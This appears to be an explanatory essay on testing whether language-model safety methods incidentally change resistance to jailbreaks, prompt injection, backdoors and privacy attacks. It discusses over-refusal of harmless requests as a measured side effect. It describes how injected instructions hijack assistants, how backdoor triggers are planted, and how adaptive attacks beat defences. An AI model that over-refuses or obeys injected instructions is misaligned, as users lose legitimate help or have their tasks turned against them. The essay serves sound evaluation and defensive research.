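# Testing a safety method for security properties it was not designed to provide

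## What a secondary security property is

Developers use many training methods to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, safer. One method makes a model less inclined to flatter its user, and another teaches it whose instructions to follow when instructions conflict. Such a method can also change how well the model resists people who set out to misuse it. That resistance is a *secondary security property* if changing it was not the method's primary goal. Testing the property means finding out whether the resistance really changed and whether the method caused the change.

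In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained the existing model further on new examples) to follow a ranking of instructions. The system message, which the application's developer writes, ranks above the user's messages, and these rank above text from tools such as a web browser. The team deliberately kept jailbreaks out of the training data. A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its training taught it to refuse. The model's resistance to jailbreaks still rose by more than 30% on the team's measure.

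The gain is probably not something that any extra training would have produced, since the baseline model went through similar fine-tuning on general capability data. The attacks were weaker evidence, because they were jailbreaks already in circulation and none was designed against the new model. The new model also did worse than the baseline on two tests of harmless requests, one of them made of innocent questions wrapped in jailbreak-like text, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse jailbreak-like wording. According to the appendix, the jailbreaks were placed in the system message, though this may be a slip for the user message. If the appendix is correct, the jailbreaks held the highest rank in the conversation, and giving priority to higher-ranked messages can't by itself explain why the model refused. The paper describes its models as "likely still vulnerable to powerful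 adversarial attacks".

Other teams have since reported similar gains from instruction-priority training, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends it as a way to stop users from switching off a model's safety behaviour. People who deploy models are already being told to rely on this effect, so it matters what kind of effect it is.

### The terms

The *primary goal* of a safety method is the effect its designers built it to have. For Wallace and colleagues, that was obedience to the ranking. They also hoped for fewer jailbreaks, which they named among the attacks that motivated the work, but they trained for the ranking. Whether a property is primary or secondary depends on the method. Jailbreak resistance is secondary for instruction-priority training but primary for a method that trains on jailbreaks.

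Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads turn it against its user's task. For example, a web page might contain a line telling an email assistant to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the intent of the user. Wallace and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include user-typed instructions that override others. The narrower sense is more useful for testing because it keeps the attacker and the victim separate.

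A *threat model* specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For example, the attacker might be a member of the public who wants usable instructions for a crime, knows which safety method the developer used, sees only the text that the model returns, and can make up to a thousand queries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences of image classifiers and similar systems, points out that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to refute. The claim that a model "resists jailbreaks" has this problem because an attacker can always break the model with enough access and never will with too little.

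A *static attack* is a fixed attack prompt written without reference to the tested model, such as a jailbreak copied from a public forum. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker optimises or redesigns against the model and method under test. Their success rates can differ greatly. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection that marks off trusted text with special delimiters. A benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search aimed at the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

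Those percentages are *attack success rates* (ASR). An ASR is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that a judge counts as successful, and a report has to specify which. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) give both in *IH-Challenge*, a follow-up from OpenAI on instruction priority. They paid 127 people to make models break higher-ranked instructions and let them refine their attacks. Against the original model, the testers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks but in only 1.5% of their attempts. After training, the figures were 11.7% and 0.4%. Both pairs describe the same campaign, but the per-attempt figures make the model look much harder to attack.

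The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Guo and colleagues used small programs as judges during training, which works for rules such as "never print this PIN". Such programs can't decide whether an answer gives real help with a crime, so jailbreak tests usually rely on another language model or on people.

*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, often ones that look harmful. For example, a model over-refuses if it won't reveal a password that the system message marks as not confidential. An evaluator who measures only safety can mistake over-refusal for security. When Guo and colleagues removed the training examples that penalised over-refusal, their model's average safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

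A *matched benign control* is the base model after training of the same length and kind on harmless data. It shows the effect of fine-tuning itself, whatever its purpose. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, trained some of their controls on school mathematics problems. In one comparison, a method meant to reduce social bias increased a model's compliance with requests for illegal acts by 56.3% relative to the base model, while training on mathematics increased it by 19.9%. Some of the first increase may therefore have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from bias reduction.

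### Why an average is the wrong measure

Most measurements of a language model are averages. A tester samples prompts and reports the share that get good answers. This is sensible when the prompts resemble what users will send. An attacker's prompts don't follow any particular pattern, because the attacker keeps trying prompts until one works and then uses it.

Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will almost certainly report that the system never fails. Someone who knows where to look may find a failing input quickly, and can then reuse it.

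The difference is easy to write down. Let $x$ be a harmful request, let $A(x)$ be all the versions of that request which an attacker could write within the threat model, and let $f$ be 1 if the model complies and 0 if it refuses. The average-case failure rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(x)\right],$$

while the rate that matters for security is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{x' \in A(x)} f(x')\right].$$

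Carlini and colleagues use the same form for image classifiers, where $A(x)$ contains every image within a small distance of the original. Testers can estimate the average from a few hundred samples, but they can't compute the maximum for a language model because $A(x)$ contains too many texts to try. They search part of $A(x)$ instead, so the success rate they reach is a lower bound on the true rate, leaving aside mistakes by the judge. They can therefore prove a weakness by finding a successful attack, but they can't prove there is none when a search with a limited budget finds nothing.

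Averages over attacks mislead in the same way as averages over ordinary prompts. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, another instruction-priority project, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested four types of prompt injection on a model without their method. The model resisted 50.84% of attacks on average, but only 4.81% of the most effective type. No attacker would choose among the four types at random, so the lower figure is much closer to what the model's owner would experience.

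Even the ASR of the worst single attack may understate the model's vulnerability. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of a set of requests, the worst single attack has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every request. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, advises testers to score each input by the best attack against it before averaging.

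Tests can also miss jailbreaks by chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same jailbreak can fail on one try and work on the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports ten generations for each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge's scores ranged from the bottom of the scale to the top. A tester who samples once will record many of these prompts as failed jailbreaks, but an attacker can try them again.

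These problems are worse for a secondary property, because the team may not expect others to attack its method as the builders of a jailbreak defence would. For example, a team that builds a method against flattery may run one public set of jailbreaks as an extra check, find a lower average success rate and report it in the paper.

### Incidental gains and retargeted methods

An *incidental gain* is an improvement in a secondary property when nobody trained or tuned the method on attacks against that property. Judging by the training data alone, the jailbreak result of Wallace and colleagues is an incidental gain. A *retargeted method* is one designed for one goal and then trained on data for another, so the second goal is also a target.

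Consistency training is an example of retargeting. It teaches a model to answer two versions of a prompt the same way, and researchers have used it to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the method to train a model to refuse both a harmful request and a jailbroken rewriting of that request. Because this training targets jailbreaks directly, any resulting jailbreak resistance is not evidence that reducing sycophancy makes models more secure.

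The two cases call for different tests because they are likely to fail in different ways. When a method has trained on attacks, the main worry is that the model learned those attacks and little else. The consistency study tests on 100 harmful requests that were not in training, but with jailbreaks in the same format, so a good score is mainly evidence about new requests rather than new kinds of jailbreak. Wu and colleagues found that this difference can matter for prompt injection. Training on adversarial examples raised their baseline model's resistance to a simple injection at the end of a document from 65.87% to 100%. When the injected text appeared at the beginning as well as the end, the same training raised resistance only from 62.02% to 64.90%. Against some other attack types, most of the gain remained after this change, so the model had learned something more general than position.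 A retargeted method therefore needs to be tested on attacks from families that its training data did not contain.

When a security gain is incidental, there are no training attacks for the model to memorise, so the question is what caused the gain. The model may now refuse more requests of every kind. Any fine-tuning might have had the same effect, or the old attack prompts may have depended on some quirk of wording that the training happened to disrupt. The evaluator therefore needs a matched benign control, a test of over-refusal, and adaptive attacks to see whether the gain survives an attacker who knows about the change.

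Whether a security property is secondary isn't always clear. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks and describe better safety as a "side-effect". But they trained against a language model that kept generating new ways to override higher-ranked instructions, and they measured the safety gain with a written safety policy in the system message. With that policy in place, a jailbreak is an attempt to override a higher-ranked instruction, which the model had been trained to resist. The gain is technically incidental under the definition, but much less surprising than it would be without the policy.

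Tuning can also turn a secondary property into a target without anyone noticing. A team that saves ten versions of a model during training and publishes the one with the best jailbreak score has selected for jailbreak resistance, even if the training data contained no jailbreaks. Meng and colleagues avoided this by choosing versions based only on the risk that each defence was meant to reduce.

### Effects in the other direction

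The secondary changes described so far are security improvements from methods with other aims. Security methods also have secondary effects, which can be harmful. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning defences, call such effects "unintended interactions". For example, adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool but also makes it easier for an attacker to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In language models, Meng and colleagues found a statistically significant change in a risk other than the one being defended against in 77.1% of 166 comparisons, and the risk rose more often than it fell.

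A defence against jailbreaks may make a model more likely to reveal private data it memorised. It may also do nothing for prompt injection, since the injected instruction is often an ordinary request, such as sending an email, which a model trained to refuse dangerous content would have no reason to refuse. If a method improves one security property, an evaluator should ask about the others before calling the model more secure.

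### The order of the work

To settle the instruction-priority case, an evaluator would first choose the risks to test, including jailbreaks and any risks the training could plausibly have made worse. The evaluator would then state the claim and its threat model in a form that a test could refute. This has to come before the attacks because, as Carlini and colleagues note, an attack outside the stated threat model may be interesting but does not break the defence.

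The evaluator then chooses attacks strong enough to threaten the claim, including adaptive ones. If an attacker could obtain the model, these should also include attacks that alter its weights, the numbers set by training. The evaluator should decide what counts as a success, who judges it, and how many tries each request gets before seeing any results that could bias those choices. If a gain remains, the evaluator looks for its cause by comparing the model with controls that had the same amount of training without the method. Many papers lack these controls, probably because they cost money to train.

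There is a result to judge only after that, and its wording should match what was tested. For Wallace and colleagues' experiment, it would be something like "known jailbreaks succeed less often against this model, but it performs somewhat worse on harmless requests that resemble them".

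## Choosing which other risks to test

Suppose a team tests a new method against ten risks that it doesn't affect, and calls a change real when chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the team has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "real" change, since $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$. If that change is an improvement, the team may report it in the paper's abstract and leave out the other nine results. An evaluator can prevent this by listing the risks before seeing any results and then reporting the results for all of them.

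Evaluators can't test every risk, so they need a way to guess which properties a method is likely to change. They can reason from what the method does to the model, or look at how similar methods affected other models.

### Predicting a side effect from its mechanism

Duddu and colleagues reason from mechanism. Their framework covers classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and it rests on the conjecture that side effects come from overfitting and memorisation. A model *overfits* when it does better on its training data than on new data. *Memorisation* concerns a single training record. For record $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct label $y_i$, it is

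$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr\left[f_{S}(x_i)=y_i\right]-\Pr\left[f_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i\right],$$

where $f_S$ is a model trained on the whole dataset $S$ and $f_{S\setminus i}$ is a model trained without record $i$. A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it trained on it.

Many attacks depend on overfitting and memorisation, which a defence can increase or reduce. Duddu and colleagues break the two down into factors, such as the size of the training set, the model's capacity (roughly, its number of parameters) and the distance between training records and the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. They used published studies to tabulate whether each factor rises or falls as each of seven defences becomes more effective and as each of eight risks increases.

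To predict a side effect, the evaluator looks up the factors that the defence and the risk have in common. A shared factor suggests that the defence raises the risk if it moves in the same direction for both, and lowers the risk if it moves in opposite directions. When the factors lead to conflicting predictions, the evaluator uses expert judgement to decide which one matters most to the attack and follows that one. Finally, the evaluator tests the prediction and checks whether the other factors alter the result.

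In the earlier example, a classifier undergoes adversarial training, which trains it on slightly altered inputs so that it resists them. The attack in that example is called *membership inference*, and its goal is to find out whether a record was in the training data. The attacker gives the model a record and checks how confident its output is. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. Adversarial training makes the model fit altered copies of its training records, which gives some records more influence over its outputs and widens the gap in confidence between training records and other records. This should make the attacker's guesses more accurate.

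The pattern in the table itself is less clear. An upward arrow below means the factor rises with the defence's effectiveness or with the risk.

| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Suggested effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Share of rare cases in the data | ↓ | ↑ | Lower |
| Reliance on attributes that stay predictive when the data change | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
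| Gap in outputs between members and non-members | ↑ | ↑ | Higher |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | ↑ | ↓ | Lower |
| Model capacity | ↑ | ↑ | Higher |

Four of the six factors suggest that the risk falls, but earlier experiments had found that it rises. Duddu and colleagues get the right answer because they treat differences in outputs as the dominant factor for inference attacks, which is sensible because the attacker reads those differences directly. However, the table's entry for those differences comes from one of the papers that reported the higher risk, so the example explains a known side effect and does not test whether the framework could have predicted it. The guideline also agrees with most of the other published results, but the table draws on much of the same literature.

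Two combinations that nobody had studied make a better test. Duddu and colleagues chose them because they already had working code for both. One paired group fairness training, which makes a classifier's predictions similar across groups such as men and women, with attacks that reconstruct a person's data from the model's output. These attacks work better when outputs differ between groups, so the team predicted that fairness training would lower the risk. On census data with ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. The team also expected the benefit to fade with more attributes, and with 20 attributes the error was 0.93 with or without fairness training.

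The other combination involved explanations, which some systems release with each prediction to show how much each attribute mattered. Duddu and colleagues predicted that explanations would help an attacker infer a property of the whole training set, such as its proportion of women. They tested whether an attack using one type of explanation could tell a dataset with 50% women from one with 10%. It was right 70% of the time on the largest network and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, on the smallest. That fits the idea that larger models memorise more. However, the team compared the attack only with random guessing, not with an attacker who sees only predictions, so we don't know how much explanations add to what predictions already reveal.

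Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the framework describes correlation, not causation, and has too few factors to predict many effects on data poisoning or model theft. A more basic problem for language models is that none of the eight risks is a jailbreak, and it's unclear what "distance from the decision boundary" would mean for an open-ended answer. They suggest that dataset size and capacity still matter for generative models, where memorisation shows up as verbatim copying. So the framework is most useful for privacy risks. For example, if a method trains repeatedly on a small set of sensitive conversations, extraction of those conversations belongs on the list of risks to test.

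For jailbreaks and similar attacks, the evaluator can likewise ask, without the table, what the method changes in the model and who could exploit the change. Instruction-priority training, for example, makes a model more obedient to its system message. This may protect against a malicious user, but it could also help a malicious developer, because the developer writes the system message.

### A library for running the tests

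Testing even a few such predictions takes a lot of programming, because researchers wrote the attacks for different datasets and models. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a Python library that removes much of this work. Amulet covers the same eight risks and supplies attacks, defences and scores in a common format, along with datasets, standard models and training code. An evaluator can train a model with a defence against one risk and then run the attack for another risk on it without rewriting either. The evaluator still has to choose which combinations to test, and the library can't yet apply two training-time defences together. It also has no jailbreak or prompt-injection attacks, so a chatbot's evaluator would have to add them.

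Waheed and colleagues used it to check whether adversarial training affects attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden trait such as sex or race. The shared factors in the earlier framework had suggested a lower risk, though Duddu and colleagues warned that an unmeasured factor might determine the outcome. On census data, the attacker's accuracy for sex rose slightly, from 65.1% to 67.4%. On a set of face photographs, accuracy for race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one training strength but was only 67.8% at the highest. Waheed and colleagues called the result inconclusive, partly because adversarial training had not worked well on the photographs. At the setting with the largest change, the defended model classified only 33% of altered images correctly, so the defence had failed there and the result provides little evidence about its side effects.

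Their experiment with a language model gives a clearer result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a *backdoor* in the training data, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears. They then trained the model with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training record so that attackers can't learn much about it. This method was not designed to stop backdoors, but it stopped small ones. In the table, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model put in the attacker's chosen class. The defended model used the stricter of two privacy settings.

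| Poisoned training records (out of 67,349) | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% |

The method limits how much one record can influence the model, but thousands of records that all push the model the same way can still teach it the backdoor. An evaluator would have reported a large incidental gain after testing only 67 poisoned records, but almost none after testing only 3,367. An evaluator who lists backdoors as a risk to test therefore also has to specify the strength of the attack.

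### Measuring side effects in 32 language models

Meng and colleagues' CrossRiskEval provides the widest set of measurements for language models. It scores each model on nine risks, and a higher score is always worse.

| Category | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | Average toxicity rating of replies to prompts from a jailbreak dataset |
| Safety | Misuse | Share of requests for illegal help that the model doesn't refuse |
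| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Error rate in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Share of stereotyped statements that the model agrees with |
| Fairness | Bias query | Share of questions built on stereotypes that the model doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Distance between the model's judgements of privacy violations and people's |
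| Privacy | Privacy query | Share of direct requests for private information that the model doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Share of replies that contain the right email address in an extraction attack |

This list would not be enough for a study of jailbreaks. The misuse score uses requests without any jailbreak. The toxicity score uses jailbreak prompts, but it measures how offensive the reply sounds, so politely written instructions for a crime could get a good score. The list also has no test of prompt injection.

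Meng and colleagues trained 18 of the models themselves by applying six methods to each of three base models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Two of the methods target safety, two fairness and two privacy. The other 14 models came from the developers of various defences, who had released them publicly. For each model, the team looked at the six risks outside the category that the method was meant to improve and calculated

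$$\text{relative change}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{after}}-\bar r_{\text{before}}}{\max\left(\bar r_{\text{before}},\ 0.001\right)}\times 100\%,$$

where each $\bar r$ is the average score over five runs. The 0.001 prevents division by zero.

Relative changes can make tiny differences look large. When one safety method raised Gemma's bias-query score from 0.2% to 0.4%, the relative change was 100%. Meng and colleagues therefore left a comparison out of their totals if the risk started at 0.05 or less and changed by less than 0.05. This removed 26 of the 192 comparisons and left the 166 used to calculate the 77.1% figure given earlier. Of the 128 significant changes, 83 were increases in risk and 45 were decreases.

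Most of that imbalance comes from the publicly released models, which had 41 increases and 8 decreases. The models that Meng and colleagues trained were split nearly evenly, with 42 increases and 37 decreases. These results support the conclusion that side effects are common, but not that they are usually harmful. All 32 models had at least one significant change, and 29 had at least one increase.

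It was hard to predict from the method alone whether a score would improve or worsen. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a privacy method that trains a model to forget chosen data, raised the misuse score from 37% to 50% on the 1B Llama model but lowered it from 47% to 41% on the 8B model and from 19% to 16% on Gemma. Direct preference optimisation, a safety method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, made the 1B model's privacy judgements worse by 28.3% but improved those of the other two models by 8.9% and 3.3%. An evaluator can use a result from another base model as a reason to test for a risk, but not as a substitute for the test.

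The evaluator also can't assume that a result holds in reverse. In the models that Meng and colleagues trained, fairness methods raised privacy risks in 14 of 17 comparisons and lowered them in 2. Privacy methods raised fairness risks in 5 of 15 comparisons and lowered them in 6. These counts come from only six models in each direction, so they're weak evidence about fairness and privacy methods in general, but they're a good reason to test each direction separately.

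#### Direct questions and extraction attacks

The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of risk. Meng and colleagues conclude that weak tests can miss a risk that stronger ones detect. Both the original Mistral 7B and a version trained with a method called Safe Unlearning refused every direct request for private information, but the extraction attack's score rose from 33.8% to 54.1% after this training. On the 1B Llama model, the same method reduced compliance with direct requests from 5.0% to 3.4%, while leakage rose from 20.0% to 22.6%.

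The opposite also happened in their data. On Gemma, Safe Unlearning raised compliance with direct requests from 2% to 31%, but the extraction score stayed at 52%. An evaluator who ran only the extraction attack would have missed this. The direct requests probably measure whether the model will discuss private information, and the extraction attack whether it will complete text with a memorised address. The list should include both tests, not only the one that looks more like an attack.

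#### The benign controls

Meng and colleagues trained their mathematics controls for four of the increases, including the earlier misuse example. They matched the learning rate, number of training steps, batch size and, broadly, which parameters the training could change.

| Base model and method | Risk | Change after the method | Change after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, NPO (privacy) | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
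| Llama 1B, Unbias (fairness) | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 8B, Unbias (fairness) | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma 2B, Task Vector (fairness) | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

In all four cases the method raised the risk more than fine-tuning on mathematics did, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to explain these increases. But the controls also shifted scores by 6% to 20%, in both directions, although mathematics has nothing to do with misuse or privacy. Many of the changes counted as significant in the study are smaller than these shifts. All four controls are for increases, so the study has no comparable evidence about the 45 decreases, which are the kind of result a developer would want to advertise as a security gain.

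Meng and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by searching for neurons, the model's small internal units, that pushed the target risk and another risk in opposite directions. In the 1B Llama model trained with NPO, they found 83 such neurons for privacy and misuse. Resetting these to their original activity undid 94.8% of the rise in the probability of a compliant opening word, while resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. When they repeated the training with those neurons' parameters frozen, the misuse score rose to 42% instead of 50%. This suggests that two risks can depend on some of the same parts of a model, a cause missing from the classifier framework. However, the search needs a pair of risks to start from, and the team applied it to only seven cases, so it can't yet produce a list of risks to test.

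### Decoding noise and repeated tests

The 77.1% figure depends on what Meng and colleagues mean by a significant change. They ran each model five times on the same prompts, with a different random seed each time, and paired the runs before and after training by seed. A seed fixes the random choices a model makes when it picks its words. They then applied a paired t-test. If $\bar d$ is the average of the five differences and $s_d$ is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

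$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{5}}.$$

With five pairs, a result is significant at the 5% level if $|t|$ exceeds 2.78, which means the average difference is more than 1.24 times $s_d$.

The seeds here affect only the choice of words. Meng and colleagues describe the test as a check against "variability induced by stochastic decoding", and they don't report retraining any defence with a different seed. The test can therefore show that two particular sets of weights behave differently on these prompts, but not that the method would cause the same change if someone else trained the model, or that the change would appear with new prompts.

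When a model's answers barely vary between runs, even a very small difference passes the significance test. After Safe Unlearning, the 8B Llama model's error rate on stereotypes fell from 59.0% to 57.9%. This drop counts as significant because the original model's score was identical in all five runs and the trained model's score had a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Many scores for the public models show no variation to three decimal places.

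Results can vary far more than this when training is repeated. In the backdoor experiments of Waheed and colleagues, five repetitions with six poisoned records and no defence gave ASRs ranging from 2.1% to 33.9%. Sampling more answers from just one of those models would not have revealed this variation.

Meng and colleagues also don't mention any correction for the number of tests. If no method had any effect, 166 tests at the 5% level would produce about eight false positives on average. That is far fewer than 128, so false positives can't explain the overall result, but individual results are less secure. The Bonferroni correction, the usual strict remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It would require an average difference of more than five times $s_d$, instead of 1.24 times. The rise in leakage on the 1B Llama model, from 20.0% to 22.6%, might well fail that test, since the scores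 in each set of five runs had standard deviations of about 4 to 5 percentage points.

A larger problem would remain even after a correction. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its behaviour will almost always change at least slightly, and with enough runs nearly all of the 166 comparisons could become significant. The percentage of significant results therefore partly measures how sensitive the test is. The size of a change matters more for deciding which risks to list, especially when it is larger than the change in a benign control.

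### Fixing the list in advance

For instruction-priority training of the kind Wallace and colleagues used, a list might look like this before anyone has trained a model:

| Risk | Reason for including it | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks typed by a user | A safety policy in the system message outranks the user | Lower |
| Harmful instructions from a developer | The model becomes more obedient to the system message | Higher |
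| Over-refusal | The model may learn to refuse anything that looks like an attack | Higher |
| Extraction of memorised personal data | Other fine-tuning methods have changed it in both directions | Unknown |
| Agreement with stereotypes | No known connection, but other safety methods have changed it | Unknown |

The following procedure would produce such a list and keep it honest.

1. Write down what the method changes in the training data, the training objective and the model's behaviour. For each change, add the risks that an attacker could exploit because of it, with the direction you expect.
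2. Add risks that similar methods have changed in other models, even if no theory explains why. Always include over-refusal.
3. For each risk, specify the prompts, the score and the strength of the attack. Where both exist, include a direct request and an attack that gets around the model's refusal.
4. Choose the one or two risks about which you intend to make a claim, and say how you will correct for testing more than one. Treat the rest as a search for problems. For every risk, state the smallest change in percentage points that would matter (the number of prompts needed to detect it follows from this).
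5. Decide how many times to train the method and the benign control, and choose which version of the model to test by its primary goal alone. Then date the list and give a copy to someone outside the team before scoring any trained model.
6. Report every risk on the list, with the scores before training, after training and for the control, including the risks that did not change and the tests that failed to run. If the results suggest a risk that was not on the list, report it as a later addition and test it again on a newly trained model before making a claim about it.

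## Stating the claim and the attacker's access

Suppose a team trains a model to flatter its users less, and then finds that published jailbreaks succeed on 14% of harmful requests, down from 31%. The team could claim that the training did not harm security, that known jailbreaks now work less often, that the model is harder to attack, or that other developers can use the method as a defence. These claims need very different amounts of evidence. The evaluator should choose one before choosing any attacks, because the claim determines which attacks are worth running.

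### Four claims of rising strength

The table turns these statements into four claims, from weakest to strongest. The scheme isn't an established standard, and the numbers are invented.

| Claim | A sentence the team could write |
|---|---|
| No measured regression | "On 1,000 harmful requests, compliance after training was at most 2 percentage points higher than before (95% confidence)." |
| Fewer static successes | "Thirty published jailbreaks succeeded on 14% of requests after training, 31% before and 29% in the benign control. We tested no attacks designed against the trained model." |
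| Fewer adaptive successes | "Attackers who knew our method, saw only final answers and had 100 tries per request succeeded on 40% of requests, compared with 65% before training and 63% in the control." |
| Fit to be relied on | "We rely on this model and an output filter to keep users of our booking assistant from seeing other customers' records. Outside testers with 5,000 tries each saw none, and we retest every release." |

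To test the no-regression claim, the team runs both models on the same requests and decides beforehand how large an increase in attack success would matter. Small tests rarely find significant differences, so a "not significant" result isn't enough to support the claim. If attacks succeed on 10 of 100 requests before training and on 12 of another 100 afterwards, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −7 to +11 percentage points, so the success rate could have doubled.

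To support the static claim, the team needs a named and dated set of attacks that it didn't use for training or tuning, along with the benign control and a test of over-refusal. Success on these tests is weak evidence of resistance to attackers who adapt, as the automated search that broke Spotlighting showed.

The adaptive claim requires the attacker to redesign the attack for each model in the comparison, with the same access and budget. An attack tuned only to the base model may fail on the trained one simply because the two models differ. The budget should include preparation as well as the final tries. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model to write prompt injections by trial and error, rewarding it when one worked. When they trained it directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, it never produced a successful injection to learn from and finished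 with a 0% success rate. When they trained it on two easier models first, it reached 45.0% within ten tries. Reporting only the ten tries would have hidden the reason for the difference. A zero from an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence unless the same attack has worked on a comparable model.

The reliance claim is about a whole system in a particular use. Supporting it requires adaptive tests of that system with its safeguards on, preferably by outsiders, and an estimate of the harm one successful attack would do. A long run of failed attacks is not enough. Willison (2026) discusses 6,000 failed attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but still advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

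Some arithmetic supports his caution. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$. For 6,000 attempts that is 0.05%, so an attacker who sends 10,000 emails could still expect up to five successes. This limit holds only if future attacks resemble past ones, and an adaptive attacker will try different ones.

The same model was much weaker in a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, which took its figures from Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), prompt injections against Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. With safeguards on, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. Neither the email result nor the coding result would have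 justified relying on the model in the graphical interface.

Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But by the same rule, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of scenarios like these. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that summarises web pages, but probably not for one that can transfer money.

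### Whether authors can skip adaptive attacks

A team that set out to reduce flattery may object that it never offered a defence, so it shouldn't have to run adaptive attacks. The objection has some force, because these attacks take skill and money. Even Yin and colleagues, who specialise in them, couldn't afford to train their attacker against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. If every report of a side effect required such a test, many teams would probably report none, and evaluators would lose an important way to learn which risks to check.

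The team may skip adaptive attacks if it makes only the no-regression claim or the static claim. The tests it needs depend on what it claims, whatever the method was designed for. If the abstract says that the method "improves robustness to jailbreaks", readers will take this as a claim about people who adapt their attacks as they try to break the model.

Yin and colleagues ran the attacker they had trained on Terra against GPT-5.6-Sol without further training, and it succeeded in 7.3% of cases within ten tries. They present this as a sign that training against Sol could work, and explicitly not as a measurement of how well Sol resists attack.

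Careful wording doesn't stop other people from making the stronger claim later, as happened when instruction-priority training was recommended to developers on a leaderboard. Putting the limitation in the same sentence as the number makes this less likely, since readers often quote the number alone. A developer who wants to rely on the method is responsible for the adaptive tests, because the developer is now making the stronger claim.

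### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with *white-box* access can read the model's weights, and so can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use the results to guide the search for a successful attack. An attacker with *black-box* access can only send inputs and read outputs. Yin and colleagues define this as being able to query the model without seeing its weights or its logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Evaluators need a separate set of tests for an attacker who can also change the weights.

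These two labels leave out details that can change the result. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. An attacker who can choose between them would therefore use the API.

An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts and on safeguards outside the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a success rate against Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For the earlier Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The lower figure matters to a customer, but a team that wants to know what its training did should use the higher one, because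 safeguards can hide a change in the model.

### Extra reasoning time

Research on reasoning time shows how much a result can depend on the attacker's access. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can adjust how many it writes. Developers built this feature to improve answers to hard problems, so any security gain is incidental.

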